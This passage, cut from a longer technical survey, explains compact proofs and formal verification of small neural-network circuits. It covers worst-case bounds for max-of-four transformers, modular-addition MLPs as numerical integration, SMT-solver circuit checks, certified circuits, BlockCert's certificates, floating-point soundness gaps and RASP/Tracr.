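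For a network this small, several of the more elaborate strategies take as much computation as the plain sub-cubic one and give weaker guarantees. They would have an advantage only for larger networks, where multiplying out the full tables takes the largest share of the computation.

### Assuming the worst of what nobody understands

Mean and resample ablation replace an unexplained component's output with a typical value. A proof cannot do this, because it must also hold on inputs where the output is atypical. Gross and colleagues describe their proofs as worst-case ablations, which replace whatever the proof does not explain with the values that would make the network perform worst.

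A small error can have a large effect under this rule. The scoring table is the product of four matrices. One pattern, in which the score rises with the number, accounts for almost all of the table and is about 600 times as strong as the next. The proof can avoid multiplying the matrices out by splitting off the strongest patterns from each and handling them exactly. This leaves a product of four matrices that look like noise, and the proof must bound how much this product could change the difference between two attention scores.

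Gross and colleagues compared several ways of finding that limit for one network. Moving up by one number raises the attention score by about 7 on the same scale, so we can convert each limit into steps between numbers.

| How the proof limits the leftover | Largest possible change | In steps |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply everything out and look | 1.85 | 0.3 |
| Multiply everything out, then use its largest stretch factor | 10.7 | 1.5 |
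| Multiply partway, then compare entries within rows | 5.7 | 0.8 |
| Multiply the four largest stretch factors | 43 | 6 |
| Compare entries within rows, with no multiplying out | 97 | 14 |
| Multiply the four overall sizes | 2,732 | 390 |

A stretch factor, or singular value, is the amount by which a matrix lengthens a vector in a particular direction. The overall size, or Frobenius norm, combines all of a matrix's entries into one number. The leftover actually changes attention by less than a third of a step. The method in the table that takes the least compute has to allow for a change of 390 steps, although the whole range, from 0 to 63, is only 63 steps.

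The limits grow because errors multiply. If ten successive estimates were each three times too large, the combined estimate would be about 59,000 times too large. Here, the largest stretch factors of the four matrices are about 4, 1.4, 1.4 and 4, with a product of about 30. The leftover can reach that figure only if the direction each matrix stretches most is also the direction the next one stretches most. There is no reason to expect this alignment from noise, but there is also no short argument from noise that rules it out. The only way Gross and colleagues found to rule it out was to multiply the matrices, which the proof was meant to avoid.

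They suspect that many networks have no short, human-readable explanation of why their errors don't build up. If so, understanding the main mechanism better will not remove the problem. One alternative they mention is to replace worst-case guarantees with heuristic estimates of typical behavior.

### Does a better explanation give a better bound?

Gross and colleagues found that shorter proofs depended on more knowledge of the mechanism. They measured this knowledge by counting the free parameters each proof leaves to enumeration. The count fell from about 2³⁰ for brute force to 2¹⁴ for the cubic proof and 2¹² for some sub-cubic proofs.

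However, the bounds got worse as the proofs used more understanding of the network. Gross and colleagues attribute this to compression, since a shorter description of the network normally leaves something out. But among proofs of the same type, the bound was higher when the network's scoring table was closer to the single pattern expected from the explanation. For the type of proof with the clearest trend, this closeness accounted for about 41% of the variation in the bound between networks.

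Ayonrinde and Jaburi compared four interpretability methods against criteria from the philosophy of science and judged compact proofs promising because they take many of those criteria into account. A bound gives a score that researchers cannot inflate by choosing favorable examples, but the score also depends on the ingenuity of whoever wrote the proof. The averaging trick doubled the bound without reducing the number of free parameters, so a low score can mean either a poor explanation of the network or a clumsy proof.

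### What a 95% bound leaves open

These proofs give lower bounds on average accuracy, and a bound below 100% doesn't exclude failures. The cubic proof leaves 4.7% of inputs uncovered, or about 790,000 sequences. The networks fail on about 13,000 on average, and the bound alone can't be used to identify which ones. The 95.3% bound is also far below the 99.9999% in the known-good standard.

The guarantee is more specific than an average, though, because the network is certainly right on every sequence that the procedure counts. For sequences of four numbers, one could finish the check by running the network on only the remaining sequences, which would take about a twentieth of the runs that brute force needs.

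Gross and colleagues also applied the cubic proof to longer sequences, using networks that find the largest of 5, 10 or 20 numbers. The average bounds were 94.1%, 91.4% and 88.4%, and each took under two minutes. For 20 numbers there are about 10³⁶ possible inputs, and they estimate that checking them all by brute force would take 2⁷⁰ times as much compute as training GPT-3. The 11.6% of inputs that the proof leaves uncovered amount to about 10³⁵ sequences, which are also too many to check by running the network.

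If only average accuracy matters, a random sample gives a tighter estimate than the proof. Ten thousand random sequences would estimate an accuracy near 99.5% to within about 0.15 percentage points, with 95% confidence, while the proof guarantees only that accuracy is at least 88.4%. The proof adds certainty about the sequences it covers.

Knowing the mechanism also helps locate possible failures that neither method would find. At the measured rate, three 49s get 87% as much attention as a single 50, so a four-number network should still answer 50, but only narrowly. In a 20-number sequence, nineteen 49s would get 5.5 times as much attention as one 50, so a network with the same rate would probably answer 49. A random test would almost never include such a sequence. Training on longer sequences may produce a steeper rate, but this case is still worth testing.

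### Adding on a circle

Unlike most transformers, the largest-of-four networks have no MLP. MLPs make proofs harder because a non-linear step between their matrices prevents us from multiplying the matrices into a single table in advance. This step is often ReLU, which keeps positive values and sets negative ones to zero.

Researchers have mostly studied this problem on modular addition, which means adding two numbers and taking the remainder after dividing by $p$. If $p=59$, for example, adding $a=40$ and $b=30$ gives 11. The one-layer transformer that Nanda and colleagues analysed in 2023 performs this task by placing each number on a circle. Adding one turns through a fixed angle, and adding $p$ returns to the starting point, so adding two numbers means adding their angles.

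The network scores each possible answer $c$ by how close it is to the combined angle. If one unit is $m/59$ of a full turn, the score is

$$\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi m\,(a+b-c)}{59}\right)$$

For 40+30 this equals 1 when $c$ is 11, since 70 − 11 is 59. The neighbouring answer 12 scores 0.994 when $m$ is 1, but only 0.29 when $m$ is 12. The network adds the scores for several values of $m$, called frequencies, and only the right answer scores 1 at every frequency.

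Later in 2023 Zhong and colleagues found a second way to reach these scores. They called Nanda and colleagues' algorithm the clock and the new one the pizza. In the clock, the MLP multiplies the coordinates of the two points to get the combined angle. In the pizza, the network first averages the two points. The midpoint's angle is halfway between theirs, and the MLP doubles it to get the combined angle.

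The two algorithms differ in where they are weak. The midpoint of two points on opposite sides of a circle is close to the centre, so it has almost no direction left to double. In the pizza, the score at each frequency therefore shrinks by the factor

$$\left|\cos\!\left(\frac{\pi m\,(a-b)}{59}\right)\right|$$

For $m=12$ and the numbers 27 and 0, this factor is less than 3%, so the network has to get the answer from other frequencies. A clock has no such weak pairs, so two networks could answer all 3,481 questions correctly but come closest to failing on different ones.

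### The MLP as numerical integration

Nanda and colleagues described what goes into the MLP and what comes out, but not how the MLP computes its output. Zhong and colleagues did the same, and confirmed the doubling by running the MLP on every input. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) explained the computation for pizza networks with $p=59$ in *Modular addition without black-boxes*.

These networks are transformers only in a limited sense. They have one layer and four heads, but the researchers fixed the attention at one half on each number, so it doesn't vary with the input. Each network therefore reduces to a linear code for each number, an MLP, and a linear readout. In Nanda and colleagues' network, by contrast, attention could vary with the input.

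Yip and colleagues found that nearly every one of the 512 neurons in one network's MLP works at a single frequency. Each neuron responds most strongly at a particular angle $\phi$ on the circle, and its output weights follow a wave shifted by almost exactly $2\phi$. The neurons' angles are spread fairly evenly around the circle. The researchers checked that their results also held for 150 other networks.

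To see why this doubles the angle, write $s$ for half the combined angle of $a$ and $b$, and $\theta_c$ for the angle of the answer $c$. A neuron with angle $\phi$ contributes roughly $\mathrm{ReLU}[\cos(s+\phi)]\cos(\theta_c+2\phi)$ to the score of $c$. If there were a neuron for every angle, the sum over neurons would become an integral with an exact value:

$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \mathrm{ReLU}[\cos(s+\phi)]\,\cos(\theta_c+2\phi)\,d\phi = \tfrac{2}{3}\cos(2s-\theta_c)$$

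The right-hand side contains $2s$, the full combined angle, and is largest when the answer's angle equals $2s$. A real network has finitely many neurons, so it approximates the area under the curve with rectangles, one per neuron. The neuron's angle determines where on the curve the rectangle's height is measured, and the size of the neuron's weights determines the width.

This turns a question about an opaque MLP into one about the accuracy of a rectangle rule. Yip and colleagues write $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ as $x/2 + |x|/2$ and treat the two terms separately. The $x/2$ term is linear and integrates to zero, so the proof can handle it with precomputed tables. For the $|x|/2$ term, the slope of the curve $|\cos(s+\phi)|\cos(\theta_c+2\phi)$ never exceeds 2. Each rectangle's error is therefore at most the integral, across its width, of twice the distance to the point where its height is measured.

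In the network Yip and colleagues studied most closely, neighbouring angles at one frequency are about 0.054 apart, which suggests roughly 116 neurons around the circle. If the angles were perfectly evenly spaced, the total error would be at most 0.17, or about 20% of the integral's average size of about 0.85. The real angles are less evenly spaced, so the guarantee is weaker. Yip and colleagues call a bound non-vacuous if the error is smaller than the quantity the MLP is supposed to compute, and they report bounds that meet this condition.

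The computation takes time proportional to the number of weights in the MLP and doesn't run the MLP on every pair. A compact proof should achieve this, but the result proves less than the result for the largest of four numbers. It bounds the average relative error of the MLP's output without establishing how many sums the network gets right. Checking all 3,481 possible questions would quickly show how many it does.

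Yip and colleagues also explain why networks that seemed to use the pizza algorithm had scores closer to a clock's than they should have been. Their explanation is that these networks also use frequencies twice as high as their main ones. Doubling the frequency makes a half turn between two numbers a full turn, which brings opposite points together, so the second frequency is strongest where the first is weakest.

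### Rival explanations of group operations

Modular addition is a group operation. A group is a set of reversible actions in which doing one after another always gives an action in the set. The rotations of a circle form a group, and so do the shuffles of a row of cards, though the order of the shuffles can change the result. A network trained on a group operation takes two actions as input and must output their combination. Mathematicians describe general groups with matrices instead of angles, assigning a matrix to each action so that multiplying the matrices corresponds to combining the actions.

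The two contradictory explanations that Ayonrinde and Jaburi discuss concern networks of this kind. Chughtai and colleagues published one in 2023, and Stander and colleagues published the other in 2024.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues proposed a third account in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) and used it to build compact proofs. They call the mechanism the ρ-set circuit, after the usual symbol for the assignment of matrices to actions. According to *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026), another paper on compact proofs, the more detailed explanation of group operations gave a tighter bound for the same length of proof.

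This is a fairer way to compare two explanations than checking how well each fits a set of experiments. Each explanation leads to its own procedure for computing a bound, and every procedure is valid for any network, so a wrong explanation can make the bound looser but not false. If one explanation gives a much higher bound for the same amount of computation, it includes something about the weights that the other leaves out. This doesn't show that it is the only correct explanation, because a cleverer proof based on the other might do as well. Jaburi, who helped write these proofs, is also one of the two people who recommend compact proofs as a standard for judging explanations.

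### Writing the proof without a person

Gross, Yip, Wu and their colleagues all had to write a proof by hand for each task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* identifies this as the main obstacle to extending such proofs to larger networks and describes a way to avoid it. Somani instead avoids hand-written proofs by giving the circuit to a solver.

A crosscoder is a separate network trained to describe the transformer's internal vectors. It uses one list of features for all layers, and each feature corresponds to a direction in the vectors at every layer. It describes the transformer's state on a given input with a small number of these features. If a general method could turn any crosscoder into a proof, nobody would have to study each transformer separately.

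The recipe works through the layers in order. Let $\varepsilon_{l-1}$ be a limit on how far the crosscoder's description is from the real vector after layer $l-1$, and let $K_l$ be the most that layer $l$ can magnify a difference between two vectors. Then

$$\varepsilon_l \le K_l\,\varepsilon_{l-1} + (\text{new error in layer } l)$$

If the layer starts from the crosscoder's description instead of the real vector, the new error is the difference between the layer's output and the description at the next layer. After the last layer, the accumulated limit bounds how much higher the network's loss could be than the loss computed from the description.

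Checking every combination of features would make this proof as long as a brute-force proof. The recipe therefore treats the features as if they acted separately, with one dominant feature for each neuron, and counts everything the other features do as error. In a 33-million-parameter language model that writes simple children's stories, the dominant feature accounted for only 30% of the total input to a neuron on average. Penalising interactions while training the crosscoder raised this to 60% with almost no loss in the quality of the description, and to 80% with a moderate loss.

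This gives a nontrivial bound for a single MLP layer but not for the whole model, and the researchers had not expected one there. At every layer, the term $K_l\,\varepsilon_{l-1}$ multiplies the previous layer's error by $K_l$, so the compounding that weakened the proofs for a one-layer network is worse here. The researchers have a formula for the interaction error in MLP layers, only a first attempt at one for attention, and none yet for the rescaling step that most language models use between layers.

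The claim to be proved is also different for a story-writing model. For the task of finding the largest of four numbers, the specification gives the right answer for every possible input. Story writing has no such specification, so the goal is to prove that the model has a low loss on the training texts. Even a successful proof would not cover how the model continues a story outside those texts.

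## Can a solver check a circuit against a reference program?

In place of a hand-written proof, Somani uses an SMT solver, a program that either finds values satisfying a set of constraints or proves that none exist. The researcher writes down which inputs are allowed, how the circuit computes its output, and the opposite of the claim. To check that a circuit $C$ agrees with a reference program $P$ over a domain $D$, the solver looks for a disagreement:

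$$\exists x \in D:\ C(x) \ne P(x)$$

If the solver proves that no such $x$ exists, the claim holds on every input in $D$. If it finds one, that input is a counterexample, and anyone can confirm it by running the circuit. The solver can also run out of time or return "unknown", which leaves the claim neither proved nor disproved.

Suppose training left one wrong weight in the threshold network for the carry bit, so that $a=7$ adds 6.4 to the weighted sum instead of 7. The constraints are that $a$ and $b$ are digits, that the network outputs a carry when the sum exceeds 9.5, and that its output is wrong. The solver returns $a=7$, $b=3$, which gives a sum of 9.4 and is the only one of the 100 pairs on which the network fails. With the weight corrected, the constraints have no solution.

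A ReLU is also easy to write down. If $y=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, then either $x\ge 0$ and $y=x$, or $x<0$ and $y=0$. Each ReLU doubles the number of cases, so 30 ReLUs give about a billion, but the solver can often discard large groups of cases at once.

### Which parts are hard to encode

Solvers are most dependable when every constraint is linear, apart from choices between cases. In a linear constraint, each unknown is multiplied only by a constant. An ordinary transformer breaks this rule in several places, and Somani has a substitute for each:

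| Part | Difficulty | Substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax, which turns scores into attention weights | Exponentials and division | Sparsemax |
| Layer normalisation, which rescales each vector | Division by a standard deviation, which needs a square root | A fixed scale, absorbed into neighbouring weights |
| Query-key product, which gives the attention scores | Multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input | A fixed rule for which positions to read |
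| GELU, the smooth curve in GPT-2's MLPs | Not made of straight pieces | LeakyReLU, which is |

Sparsemax finds the set of non-negative weights summing to one that lies closest to the scores. For the scores 1, 0.6 and −0.5, it gives weights of 0.7, 0.3 and 0, while softmax gives about 0.53, 0.35 and 0.12. Sparsemax subtracts the same number from each score (here 0.3) and sets any negative result to zero, so the function is piecewise linear.

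Researchers disagree about which of these parts is the main obstacle. *Vertex-Softmax* (2026) attributes the difficulty of verifying transformers to softmax attention, while *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) attributes it to the query-key product. Ataei proves that if the query and the keys can each vary within a box, finding the exact worst case for a single head is NP-hard even with two tokens, so no known method is fast on every instance. If the query is fixed, he can compute the exact worst case efficiently with the softmax still in place.

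The two papers address partly different problems. *Vertex-Softmax* takes a range for each attention score as given, so its problem starts after the query-key product. Separate ranges lose information about how the scores are related. For example, if one token's score is $q$ and another's is $-q$, with $q$ between −1 and 1, the ranges allow both scores to equal 1, which is impossible.

An earlier experiment supports Ataei. In *Are Transformers More Robust?* (2022), Liao, Cheng and colleagues replaced softmax with sparsemax and made layer normalisation linear, but the products remained, so they needed an optimiser that handles quadratic constraints. *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (2023) improved the treatment of softmax and left tight bounds for the products to future work. As of 2026, *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed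 Abstraction Refinement* still describes transformer verification as at a very early stage.

### Four properties of a small circuit

Somani checks four properties of a circuit over its declared domain:

- **Agreement.** The circuit chooses the same token as the reference program on every input.
- **Edge necessity.** For each connection, or edge, there is at least one input on which setting its contribution to zero changes the choice.
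- **Invariance.** Inputs that differ only in ways irrelevant to the task get the same choice.
- **Robustness.** The choice stays the same if every number in the final internal vector shifts by up to $\epsilon$.

These are less independent than they look. If the reference program ignores the irrelevant differences, as it should, then invariance follows from agreement. Robustness is the only one of the four that covers infinitely many cases, and without a final normalisation it reduces to a formula. Let $m$ be the lead of the chosen token $y$ over a rival $t$, and let $u_y$ and $u_t$ be the weights that turn the final vector into their scores. The choice is safe exactly when

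$$m > \epsilon \sum_i |u_{y,i}-u_{t,i}|$$

because the worst shift moves every coordinate by the full $\epsilon$ in the direction that helps the rival.

The first network Somani checked has about 8,000 parameters and a vocabulary of 32 tokens. He trained it on two tasks: closing a quotation with the matching mark, and choosing a square or curly closing bracket. Each task has 128 inputs. With $\epsilon=0.01$, the solver verified all four properties for a three-edge quotation circuit and a six-edge bracket circuit.

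But success depended on the training run. When Somani retrained the same design, the robustness check returned "unknown" for both tasks, even at a tenth of the original $\epsilon$. The design replaces layer normalisation with BandNorm, which is made of linear pieces. On 64 of the 128 inputs in each task, a small shift could move the vector from one piece to another, and his proof method covered only one piece at a time. He found no wrong choices, so the retrained network may have been robust anyway. A network without normalisation passed at every size of shift he tried. It also needed fewer constraints, about 66,000 per edge instead of 113,000 for a circuit of the same shape.

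### Searching for an exact circuit at GPT-2 scale

Somani's larger model has the dimensions of GPT-2 small, with 144 attention heads in 12 layers. He trained it with sparsemax and LeakyReLU, then replaced all 25 layer normalisations with fixed scales over 5,000 further training steps. Replacing them raised the model's loss on web text by only 0.0087. With all the changes, the loss was 3.206, compared with 3.134 for an ordinary model he trained as a baseline. Most of that increase came from sparsemax.

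Even then, circuits extracted from the model were too hard for the solver because of their query-key products. Somani also had trouble finding a small circuit that was exact. In a pilot, both circuits looked perfect on 128 prompts, but these were just 16 templates repeated eight times each. He then ran three rounds, each time choosing a circuit using all the prompts seen so far and testing it once on new ones.

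| Round | Prompts for choosing the circuit | New test prompts | Quotation circuit right on | Bracket circuit right on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 256 | 256 | 256 | 247 |
| B | 512 | 256 | 256 | 255 |
| C | 768 | 512 | 511 | 512 |

The quotation circuit in round C had 17 edges. The bracket circuit had 340 edges and 158 nodes, including all 144 heads. The model's 144 heads, 12 MLP layers, input and output add up to 158, so the search evidently kept every component and removed only connections.

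Both tasks require the same algorithm, finding the opening mark and copying its type. Somani therefore attributes the difference to how this model spreads the two behaviours across its components, not to the difficulty of the tasks. If many heads each add a little to the correct bracket's lead, deleting any group of them could change the model's answer when that lead is small.

That explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't show that the bracket task needs all 144 heads. In round C, Somani changed his selection rule to prefer the circuit with the largest worst-case lead, using fewer edges only to break ties. This rule may favour large circuits, and he does not claim to have ruled out smaller ones. The perfect score also doesn't rule out errors, since by the 3/N rule, 512 correct answers are consistent with an error rate of up to about 0.6% on prompts of the same kind.

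### How retraining routed around the program

Somani next replaced the attention in the quotation circuit with program heads, which a solver can handle. A program head reads from positions chosen by a fixed rule about token identities and positions, such as "read the last quotation mark". What the head copies still depends on learned weights, but it doesn't compute a query-key product. The idea is close to that of Transformer Programs, which are trained under constraints that allow them to be converted into readable code. *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)* (2026) covers their verification.

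Installing a program head disturbs the rest of the network, so Somani retrained the network to recover its behaviour. In the 8,000-parameter model, ordinary retraining worked almost perfectly by the usual measures, but the network solved the task another way and no longer relied on the programs. He then penalised the network for doing well with a program head switched off, and a different, later head took over the task. The circuits depended on their programs and passed all four checks only after he suppressed the heads both singly and together and replaced the new head with a program too.

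This approach failed at GPT-2 scale. After further adjustments, the retrained model answered every prompt correctly, but it still did so with both program heads switched off.

To find out where the bypass came from, Somani tested the model as it was before he installed any programs. With the two original heads switched off, it still answered 1,256 of 1,280 prompts (98%) correctly. The bypass already existed for those prompts, and retraining had extended it to the other 24.

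Somani solved this by freezing every weight outside the program heads and training only weights that have no effect when those heads are off. With the heads off, the network is therefore the same before and after training, so training cannot create or extend a bypass. He recorded cryptographic fingerprints of the frozen weights so that others can check that those weights did not change.

Training only two numbers, one for the output strength of each program head, was enough for the model to get all 1,280 prompts right. Somani kept a version with more trainable weights because it modelled ordinary text slightly better. The old bypass is still there, and the model still gets 1,256 prompts right with the program heads off.

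### The three-edge circuit

A final search for the smallest sufficient circuit dropped one of the two program heads, leaving a chain of three edges from the input to the first MLP layer, then to the remaining program head, then to the scores for the two quotation marks. This circuit passed all four checks on the 1,280 prompts. The smallest shift that could change any choice was 0.01515 per coordinate, above the required 0.01. The fixed normalisation near the model's output uses a standard deviation of about 0.3, so the guaranteed 0.01 is around 3% of the typical spread.

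For a given prompt, the program head's rule selects known positions, and exact arithmetic shows which side of zero each LeakyReLU input falls on. This reduces the circuit to a calculation with fractions, leaving almost nothing for the solver to do. Somani's full check took 67 seconds, with no measurable time spent on solver search. An earlier encoding that kept the intermediate values as unknowns took about 494 seconds to build for one prompt, so building it for every prompt would have taken about a week.

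At this scale, therefore, an exhaustive check in exact arithmetic establishes agreement. Somani acknowledges this and says his framework adds the edge and robustness results and an auditable link from the weights to the arithmetic. The edge result is not surprising for a chain, because cutting any link stops information about the prompt from reaching the output. The circuit should then give the same answer every time and get one of the two classes wrong. Somani found this for every edge, with 640 failures each.

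The most important limit, which he states himself, is that he built and calibrated the object he verified rather than finding it in the original model. He does not claim that the original attention heads follow the installed rule, or that the unmodified model contains a three-edge circuit. He used the same 1,280 prompts to choose, calibrate and check the program, and makes no claim about other prompts. He has not verified a bracket circuit at this scale.

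### Checking an explanation without changing the model

Somani also tried a method that does not modify the network. He trained a small ReLU network to imitate a circuit on a limited set of abstract inputs, then used the solver to check whether a proposed program ever disagrees with the imitation. A proof about the imitation applies to the original circuit only on inputs where the two have been compared. Related work verifies sparse stand-ins for the layers of language models.

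For a bracket-counting circuit, the solver proved that the program and the imitation agree on every input in this set. For a quotation circuit, the proposed program had matched every example used to develop it, but the solver found a mismatch on an input made up of an exclamation mark, a double quotation mark and another exclamation mark. The program closed the quotation with a double mark, while the original circuit and the imitation both used a single one. The program's answer looks right, since the input contains no single marks. The counterexample therefore refutes the program as a description of the circuit and also exposes what seems to be an error in the circuit.

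### Circuits that match the model over continuous regions

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) uses a verifier while searching for the circuit. The verifier compares the circuit with the full network, not with a reference program, over a continuous region of inputs, such as every image whose pixels differ from a given image by at most $\epsilon$. To do this in a single query, the paper joins the network and the circuit into one larger network with a shared input, and the verifier checks whether their outputs differ by at most a tolerance $\delta$.

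The search starts from the full network and tries deleting its parts one at a time. It deletes a part only if the verifier can certify that the remaining circuit stays within the tolerance everywhere in the region. A comparison search tested each deletion on sample images instead, and the verifier was then used to check how many of the resulting circuits stayed within the tolerance everywhere in the region.

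They used four small vision networks, none of them a transformer:

| Network's task | Size of sampled circuit | Sampled circuits that held over the region | Size of certified circuit | Time to find certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
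| Aircraft taxiing (TaxiNet) | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

Sizes are average numbers of neurons for the digits and of image filters for the other tasks. The certified circuits all hold over the region, because the search deletes a part only when it can certify the deletion. The sampled circuits passed every test on the images themselves but usually failed on inputs near them. Fixing these failures took only one to three more parts on average.

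Each circuit covers only small regions around three test images, and for the digits each pixel could change by at most 0.01. When the limit was 0.05, none of the sampled circuits held, and the certified circuits grew from about 16 neurons to 29, nearly the whole network. The taxiing circuit already includes 6.8 of its network's eight filters.

A certified circuit can also disagree with the network about the answer. For most tasks, the tolerance limits only how much the correct class's score can differ between the circuit and the network. For the digit network that difference could be as large as 2, so another class might score higher in the circuit. Hadad and colleagues also tested a stricter condition on the digit network, which required the correct class to score higher than every other class, and 73% of sampled circuits met it.

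Hadad and colleagues' second guarantee concerns patching, which means choosing values for the parts outside the circuit. Zero and mean ablation each use one choice of values, but this guarantee requires the circuit to work with every combination of values that those parts produce on inputs in the region. Between 33% and 63% of circuits found with zero or mean ablation met this requirement. The certified circuits were about as large as the others, but for the photographs they kept about 66 of 72 filters, and the search took an hour and a half.

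They also examine what it means for a circuit to be minimal. Suppose a network has two input bits, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and combines six parts by exclusive or, which gives 1 when an odd number of them are 1:

$$v_1=x_2,\quad v_2=v_3=x_1,\quad v_4=v_5=x_1\oplus x_2,\quad v_6=0$$

The duplicates cancel, so the network outputs $x_2$. Several circuits do the same, and each is minimal in a different sense:

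- In $\{v_1,\dots,v_5\}$, at least one part is essential, namely $v_1$. This is quasi-minimal.
- In $\{v_1,v_2,v_3\}$, removing any one part breaks the circuit, but removing $v_2$ and $v_3$ together does not. This is locally minimal.
- In $\{v_2,v_4\}$, removing any part or group of parts breaks the circuit. This is subset-minimal.
- $\{v_1\}$ is the smallest circuit of all, which makes it cardinally minimal.

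Somani's edge necessity is local minimality, so a circuit that meets it could still contain two connections that cancel out. His three-edge chain cannot contain such a pair, because cutting any edge breaks the chain.

Deleting parts one at a time can stop at a circuit like $\{v_1,v_2,v_3\}$. Hadad and colleagues prove that this method reaches a subset-minimal circuit if adding parts to a working circuit never breaks it. Adding parts is always safe in this way if a working circuit must satisfy both of their guarantees, the patching region contains the input region, and any values the parts can take separately can also occur together. Real networks may not meet the last condition, because the values of different parts usually depend on each other.

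They use α,β-CROWN, a verifier that bounds each layer with linear functions and, when the bounds are too loose, splits the problem into cases. According to *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, their work and the compact proofs of Gross and colleagues are limited to small models because verification is hard to scale to modern transformers. Ataei found that on the attention heads of GPT-2 small, the bounds from CROWN, an earlier member of the same family, were typically four to twenty times looser than his own.

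### What BlockCert's certificates cover

*BlockCert* (Andric, 2025) reports certificates for much larger models: GPT-2 small, TinyLlama with 1.1 billion parameters, and three layers of a Llama model with 3 billion. For each layer, the method produces a replacement and a certificate of how closely it matches the original. Andric also proves a theorem, checked by the proof assistant Lean, that combines the layers' errors into a limit on the whole model's error.

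In these experiments, however, each replacement is a copy of the original layer, with the same structure and weights, running in different software. Any error comes from numerical differences between the two programs. This is why a TinyLlama assembled from replacements predicted text as well as the original. The result doesn't show which algorithm the layers carry out. Andric notes that his format doesn't by itself make the weights understandable.

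The certificates also cover very few inputs. The basic test for GPT-2 used two prompts. For TinyLlama, Andric used four short prompts totaling 90 tokens, then ten harder ones totaling 251. A layer can pass if its output is within 0.01 of the original on 94% of these tokens, as long as the effect on the model's loss is small enough. Because Andric wrote the prompts by hand, the results don't support even a statistical bound for other text. He describes the certificates as empirical summaries rather than proofs.

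The theorem does not extend these results to all inputs. Like the crosscoder recipe, it combines the layers' errors after multiplying each one by the most that every later layer can magnify a difference. But Andric measured the errors only on his prompts, and the multipliers for the five TinyLlama layers he lists range from about 160,000 to 600,000. If all 22 layers had the smallest of these values, the first layer's error of 0.002 could grow to more than $10^{100}$. The largest difference he observed inside the model was about 2.

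### Exact numbers and rounded ones

Somani's proofs hold for exact arithmetic, but computers use floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of digits. In the common 32-bit format, 16,777,216 + 1 comes out as 16,777,216. The order of additions can therefore change a sum, and the order may depend on the hardware.

Rounding cannot change a verified choice if the choice's lead is larger than the total rounding error. The robustness result for Somani's circuit already allows for any error below 0.015 in each coordinate of the final vector. The scores from his exact version and from ordinary software differed by at most about one part in a hundred million. Rounding is very unlikely to cause a wrong choice on those prompts, but he measured the difference in scores and did not prove a limit on it.

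The risk is greater when a proof covers a continuous region, since some inputs may lie very near the boundary between two answers. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) presents inputs that violate the guarantees of two verifiers. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) found such inputs for a formally verified certifier that computes in exact arithmetic. For ordinary image networks, he found them only when the permitted change to the image was around a millionth or less. At the usual sizes, his search found no failures among the certified test images.

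Murray then altered a digit-recognition network to increase its rounding errors. He added a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer and cancelled the effect at the output. In exact arithmetic this changes almost nothing, but in floating point the large numbers cause large rounding errors. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images. For 24 of those, Murray found a nearby image that the network, run in floating point, classified differently. The same change to a network for small photographs invalidated at least 370 certificates, or 7.9%.

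An attacker who controls the weights can build a network that detects features of the software or hardware it runs on and changes its behaviour accordingly. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built such networks in *No Soundness in the Real World*, and the networks misled every verifier tested.

Murray addresses this by calculating how far rounding could move the outputs anywhere in the region and requiring a lead that exceeds this as well. His method rejects all the certificates he had refuted and still takes milliseconds per image. His theory covers feed-forward networks with activation functions, such as ReLU, that introduce no rounding, so it does not apply to a transformer with softmax.

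The alternative is to verify the program code that runs the network, including its rounding. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) compares eight general software verifiers on 912 such problems. Without added models of the mathematical functions, CBMC solved the most problems, 371, but gave wrong answers on another 121. ESBMC gave no wrong answers but solved only 162, running out of time or memory on the other 750.

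## Does it help to train transformers whose programs can be read?

Somani added readable heads to a network that had already learned its task another way, and the network kept bypassing them during retraining. Researchers can avoid this by constraining the network from the start of training so that they can write whatever it learns as code. They can then run, debug and check that code like any other program.

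### RASP and Tracr

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021), in *Thinking Like Transformers*, proposed a small programming language for the computations that suit a transformer. They called it RASP, short for Restricted Access Sequence Processing. It has three main kinds of operation:

- Select compares positions in pairs and marks the pairs that meet a condition, such as "these two tokens are equal". It corresponds to the pattern of an attention head.
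- Aggregate averages the values at the marked positions, as a head does.
- Element-wise operations compute something at each position separately, as an MLP does.

One example is the histogram, which labels each token with the number of times it appears, so "abbc" becomes 1221. Select marks the positions that hold the same letter, which gives each b two marks. A head can only average, though, and the average of two 1s is the same as the average of one. To fix this, the head also reads a start symbol with value 1, and every other position has value 0. A letter that appears $c$ times then gets the average $1/(1+c)$. For b this is 1/3, which an MLP can convert back into 2. A histogram therefore needs one attention layer and one MLP.

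*What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) points out that RASP allows only operations that can run on all positions in parallel. A short RASP program therefore describes a computation that a transformer can represent easily. Weiss and colleagues used this connection to work out how many layers and heads are enough for a task.

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) is a compiler that turns RASP programs into the weights of a standard transformer. According to *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability* (2024), it encodes select conditions in attention matrices and stores functions with finitely many inputs as lookup tables. Because researchers know which program a compiled network contains, they can use the network to test whether an interpretability method recovers that program. InterpBench starts from such networks and trains new ones that keep the same circuit but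 have more ordinary-looking weights.

The compiler can turn a RASP program into a transformer but can't do the reverse, and a network trained on a task need not resemble the RASP program for it. Weiss and colleagues compared trained networks with RASP programs and found that the similarity varied. For string reversal, the attention patterns only partly matched.

### How a Transformer Program learns

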